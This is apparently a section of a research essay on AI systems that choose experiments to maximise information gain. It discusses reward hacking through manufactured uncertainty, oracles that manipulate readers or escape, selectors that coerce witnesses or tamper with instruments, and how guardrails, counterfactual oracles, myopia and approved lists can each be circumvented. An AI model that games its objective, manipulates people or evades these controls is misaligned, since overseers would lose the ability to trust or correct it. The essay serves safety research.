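This reward is the logarithmic score again, given in steps. A model that moves from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and then to 0.9 again receives 0.85 bits in total, the same as if it had moved once. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses such a reward to train a model to ask users what they want. Its derivation assumes that the user's goal is settled before the question, which excludes the possibility that the conversation persuades the user to change it.

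The answers to the model's questions also come from outside the model. *ECHO* (2026) credits questions according to how external observations update the model's beliefs about a hidden fact. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that a misleading page can make a model less certain during document search.

Even when the answer is known, a model can earn reward without learning. The total reward is the final log probability minus the initial one, so a model that starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.9 earns 3.17 bits, compared with 0.85 for one that starts at 0.5. If training could lower the initial belief, it could increase the reward without improving the final belief. Comparing only runs that begin with the same belief removes this advantage. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes one such method, which scores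 each run relative to a group and adds a separate reward for the final answer.

That final reward matters because a model can move towards the truth without reaching it. *CIGPO* (2026) examined 3,972 runs by models that read evidence over several turns. Total gain averaged 4.06 in runs that ended with a correct answer and 2.10 in runs that ended with a wrong one. Easier questions may explain part of the difference, according to the paper.

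Checking answers against the truth does not guarantee sensible confidence either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that ordinary rewards for correct answers also make models overconfident. In the earlier example, a model earning one point per right answer does best by always giving its favourite, even though that is right only 60% of the time. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds a reward for confidence when the answer is right and a penalty for it when the answer is wrong. If the two have equal weight, a model that is right 60% of the time still does best by being as confident as possible. Under the logarithmic score, it would do best by reporting 0.6.

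### What this means for an experiment selector

The language models in these studies didn't choose experiments, but an objective based on expected information gain could have the same weakness. Training might change the system's predictions for experiment 2 so that it expected a positive result with probability 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. The experiment's estimated gain would then rise from 0.03 bits to 0.92, with no change to the instrument. If training rewarded the network that supplied these predictions for a high estimated gain, it would therefore push the network toward predicting that every experiment will be decisive.

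If a system's updating rule is fixed and its predictions are sound, it can expect to learn about A and B only through the instruments, records and people that supply its evidence. If training can also change the rule or the predictions, the score can rise without any change outside the system. The system may then have less reason to interfere with the world, but its confidence is no longer reliable evidence that it has learned anything.

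The experiments support this point about training, but they don't show what a planner would do. Training programs changed the models' weights; the models didn't decide to become more confident. The experiments mostly used small models working on mathematics and code. A planner that could edit its own beliefs would face the same choice as one that could rig a reading and then forget doing so. It would refuse the edit if it valued accuracy and judged by its present beliefs, but would make it if it valued only its future confidence.

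## Design choices that remove or limit the incentive

Designers can change what an information-seeking system has reason to do by changing its options, its score or its training. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI designing experiments might tamper with "the sources of information gain", and they suggested excluding such acts from the scope of the experiment. They also suggested modelling the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the experiment takes place.

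The second half of the remedy removes the incentive to change the system directly. A selector compares experiments by imagining a world in which someone runs each one and working out what it would learn. If its own computations are not part of that imagined world, nothing that happens there can alter them, so a plan to edit its beliefs or erase its memory gains nothing. This removes the most direct way for an action to change the selector's beliefs, but the instruments, records and witnesses have to stay in the imagined world, or there would be nothing to learn from. Repairing the broken instrument and opening the hospital's sealed files are therefore each still worth 0.53 bits.

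Excluding tampering from the scope is meant to cover those cases, but it requires a definition of tampering. A ban on altering instruments would also forbid repairs. A ban on making readings less accurate would allow any break-in that didn't reduce accuracy. The 2025 paper doesn't specify which actions count as tampering. It claims that the remedy would stop the AI from planning unintended changes to its code or its environment. This is convincing for the code, but for the environment it depends on what the designers thought to exclude.

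### Questions about a world where nobody reads the answer

Earlier work on oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, used a similar idea. An oracle can still affect the world through what people do with its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it.

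Their "counterfactual oracle" earns reward only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against the truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and only then read the answer. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

Here, I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score that an honest estimate maximises, such as minus the squared error. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The answer can't affect its score by influencing readers, provided that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system. The oracle would therefore gain no reward from an answer that persuaded people to release it.

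Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling: a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have matched the resulting profit. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. More training could not have closed the gap, because the network was learning to predict what profits would be without its forecasts.

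Someone also has to find out the truth after each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people would test the treatment even when they never saw the answer. The method therefore suits a predictor better than an experiment selector, whose answer is the test to run. If an erasure hides the selector's proposal from everyone, nobody can run the experiment. An automated laboratory could run it, but no person would have checked it first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

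### Withholding credit for one path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and suggests a person's political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit for what its actions achieve, except for anything achieved through the delicate part. The calculation replaces the delicate part's actual value with the value it would have had under some default action.

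In the paper's first example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point, and the short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person, whom the agent could push into a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is the delicate part, the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing then earns nothing extra, so the agent goes the long way. However, if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

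The same method would work on the reluctant witness, with a polite question as the default and the witness's candour as the delicate part. Pressing the witness then scores 0.03 bits, the same as asking politely, instead of 0.53, so the selector has no informational reason to make threats. If the witness later decides to speak freely, the selector can still ask and expect the full 0.53 bits.

But the objective doesn't penalize threats either. If the score rewarded saving laboratory time and threats saved even a little, the selector would make them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that side effects remain. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. They illustrate the problem with a simulated article recommender. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy,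 but preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

The method also needs a causal model. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the objective measures, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also choose the delicate part carefully. Including the condition of the instruments would remove the selector's incentive to break them for some other gain, but also its incentive to repair them.

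Everitt and colleagues found a related gap in their work on reward tampering. They studied agents that learn their objective from data a user supplies. Two of the designs removed the incentive to falsify the data but left an incentive to make it more informative, which could lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully. That remaining incentive is an information seeker's whole objective. Everitt and colleagues left the instrumental goals of agents with intrinsic objectives, such as curiosity, to future work.

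### Choosing one experiment at a time

In the example with two instruments, a selector that counts only the next experiment chooses the weak one. With one-step selection, what the system could learn later doesn't affect what it does now. The drawback is that the selector never proposes preparation that takes a separate step. People can make up for much of this loss by doing the long-term planning themselves. They can ask what experiment 1 would be worth if the strong instrument were available, get the answer of 0.53 bits, and decide whether to provide the instrument.

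Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a physical version of this restriction. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximises reward only for the current episode, so all the reward it is maximising is fixed before it could influence anything outside the room.

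However, the agent must also believe this. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might suspect its reward is really whatever the computer's memory ends up storing. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory. They therefore use a prior that penalises models for the memory they need to simulate events during an episode. If the dangerous models need more memory than the true one, a strong enough penalty means the agent will very probably end up planning only with harmless models. They conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

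In the same design, the more the agent expects to learn from an exploratory episode, the more likely it is to hand that episode over to a human mentor, who chooses every action. Information gain therefore determines how often the agent explores, but not which actions the mentor takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that exploration becomes rare over time, because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. An experiment selector built this way would never propose dangerous or ingenious experiments.

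One-step selection can also fail because of a selection process outside the system. In the article simulation, each network learned from clicks as they arrived, but every ten steps the program replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This outer loop can favour networks whose earlier recommendations made users more predictable, even though no single update rewards that. A laboratory that kept whichever selector had led to the most discoveries over a year would create the same pressure.

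Armstrong and O'Rourke raise another difficulty with limits of this kind. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. They might ask two oracles for five bits of the answer each. If they can't check the first half before reading the second, the two halves could combine into a dangerous message. Experiments that are harmless one at a time could also be dangerous together.

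### Sampling from an approved list

Sampling in the 2025 experiment generator only reduces how often the system picks its highest-scoring option, leaving every link between action and belief in place. Suppose a generator can choose among 100 ordinary experiments worth 0.05 bits each and opening sealed files, worth 0.53 bits. A system that always picks the highest-scoring option would open the files every time, while one that samples in proportion to value would open them about 10% of the time. Over twenty separate questions with the same options, the sampling system would have an 87% chance of opening them at least once.

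Designers would also be tempted to weaken the protection, because sampling wastes effort on poor experiments. If the generator sampled in proportion to the square of the value, it would choose the files 53% of the time. With the fourth power, it would choose them 99% of the time. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that adjusting a "temperature" setting can turn this type of network into an approximate optimiser.

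A list of permitted experiments is more effective because the system can't choose anything that isn't on it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people restrict the answers to a list that they have reason to think is safe. The drawback is that the system can't invent a test that nobody had considered.

Even with a safe list, the reward must be designed carefully. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that picks the most promising research project from a list. If people fund only that project, they have nothing to compare it with. They could also fund a second project chosen at random and reward the oracle for the difference between the two projects' results. The comparison is fair, but it ties the reward to real results, so the oracle gains from naming a project that its endorsement will help to succeed. The 2025 generator avoids this because its rewards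 come from simulated results.

### Checking for harm before people run the experiment

The guardrail around the 2025 generator estimates the probability that a proposed experiment violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the experiment if that probability is too high. It doesn't change the selector's objective, so opening the files is still worth 0.53 bits.

The guardrail therefore has to withstand whatever selection takes place before it. Suppose 300 harmful experiments are more informative than any safe one, and the guardrail has a 1% chance of missing each, independently of the others. There is then a 95% chance that at least one passes, in which case a selector that takes the most informative experiment that passes will choose a harmful one. Sampling instead of taking the best helps, because a harmful experiment that passes is then only one candidate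 among many. The people who run the experiment provide a second check, but only for dangers they can recognise.

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined a guardrail of this kind for released predictions. It blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. They warn that many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. For example, suppose the harm starts with a probability of 0.1%, and each of 100 releases adds 0.05 to its natural log-odds. If the threshold is 0.1, every release passes, but the probability of harm rises to about 13%. They suggest giving the whole series a risk budget, but leave the details to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency.

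### Training on fixed data, then adding the results

A system trained to predict accurately might learn to influence the data it will later have to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that each training run uses a fixed dataset. Nothing the predictor causes after its release can enter that dataset, so the current run never rewards attempts to influence future data.

The argument works well for a predictor, but it covers only part of what a selector does. Expected information gain is a forecast about data not yet collected, so a selector can assign value to future data even if its training used none. For example, a planner that used the 2025 generator's estimates to compare long sequences of actions would still favour getting better instruments.

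The results also enter training eventually, because the 2025 research cycle feeds them into the next round. The 2026 paper allows this too, as long as observations made after release are added only to a larger dataset for a later run. Training then doesn't reward any run for its effect on the next, although that effect still exists.

The failed instrument shows how an error could spread without an incentive. Suppose a laboratory adds ten of its random readings to the dataset, and the next predictor still treats them as 90% accurate. There is a 25% chance that the readings split evenly and cancel out. Otherwise, the predictor assigns at least 98.8% probability to one of the theories, and that theory is wrong half the time. The next generator would then value another run of experiment 1 at 0.03 bits or less, so it would rarely propose the test that could expose the mistake. The 2026 paper assumes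 that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect, and it does not cover attacks on data collection.

People can also restore the missing incentive between runs by keeping the generators that produced the largest recorded gains. This favours generators that relied on the failed instrument, as well as those that found ways to get better access. The 2026 paper prohibits choosing between versions of a predictor based on what happened after their release. A research programme would need the same rule for its generators, although judging a generator by its results is the natural way to improve it.

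### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Critics object that a model made to ignore its own influence predicts what would happen if its answers had no effect. People will read those answers and act on them, so the predictions will be wrong whenever those actions change the outcome. The company forecasts had this fault. The problem is worse for some experiments. A study of how doctors respond to the system's advice can't leave out the system's influence, because that influence is what the study measures.

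A forecast that ignores its own influence is sometimes more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to prevent them, so they want warnings that will prove false. On the street where patrols cut the risk of burglary from 0.7 to 0.2, the counterfactual forecast is 0.7. That is the correct risk without patrols, even though the actual burglary rate will be lower once they arrive.

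The 2026 paper has a different answer, which is to treat a released prediction as an intervention in the world. The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "how likely is y if the system releases the figure q?" It can therefore take its influence into account, but no training signal flows back to it from the consequences. A release is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The released figure must still match the predictor's estimate after the predictor accounts for the effect of releasing it. For the company, that figure is 10.5. Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals whatever forecast he hears, so infinitely many forecasts are consistent for him. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to the scaffold (the code around the predictor), which must use criteria that people can inspect, such as a lower predicted risk of harm.

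The street has no consistent forecast. The paper says that in such cases the scaffold can release the figure with the smallest mismatch. That figure is 0.5, which sends no patrols and leaves the risk at 0.7, a mismatch of 0.2. Any figure high enough to send patrols has a mismatch of more than 0.3. The most consistent release therefore leaves the street unprotected. The paper also allows explicit safety criteria, which could favour sending the patrols, but then someone has to decide which outcome the scaffold should favour. Treating predictions as interventions answers the objection about accuracy and makes this choice visible, but does not remove it.

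An experiment selector could use a similar division. It could predict all the effects of a proposed act but, as a path-specific objective does, give no credit for effects produced through certain causal paths. It would then predict that threatening a witness would make the witness more candid, but that effect would not raise the threat's score.

### Comparing the measures

The sealed hospital files are a good test because they contain genuine information, so a safeguard against false evidence doesn't protect them. Excluding the act of opening them, withholding credit for it, or leaving it off an approved list can each keep a selector away from the files, but all three depend on someone having thought of the files in advance. A harm check can cover cases that nobody listed, but it doesn't reduce what the selector stands to gain from them. A combination of these measures is therefore more promising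 than any one alone.

| Measure | Link it cuts | What it does about the sealed files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the system's computations outside the imagined world | From action directly to the system's beliefs | Nothing, unless designers also exclude the break-in | Misses real effects on the system |
| Counterfactual question | From answer through readers to score | Nothing, if the files would be just as informative | Answers describe a world without them |
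| Path-specific objective | From action through a chosen part of the world to score | Removes the gain, if access to the files counts as delicate | Needs a causal model and a stable environment |
| One experiment at a time | From action to later experiments | Nothing, if opening them is a single step | People must plan better instruments |
| Sampling | None | Makes the choice less frequent | Wastes some experiments |
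| Approved list | From unlisted actions to everything else | Rules it out, if the list omits it | No new kinds of experiment |
| Harm check and human operators | From proposal to action | Blocks it, if the guardrail or a person objects | Missed harms and slower research |
| Fixed dataset | From real results to the current training score | Stops training from rewarding it, but a planner may still value it | Learning waits for the next run |
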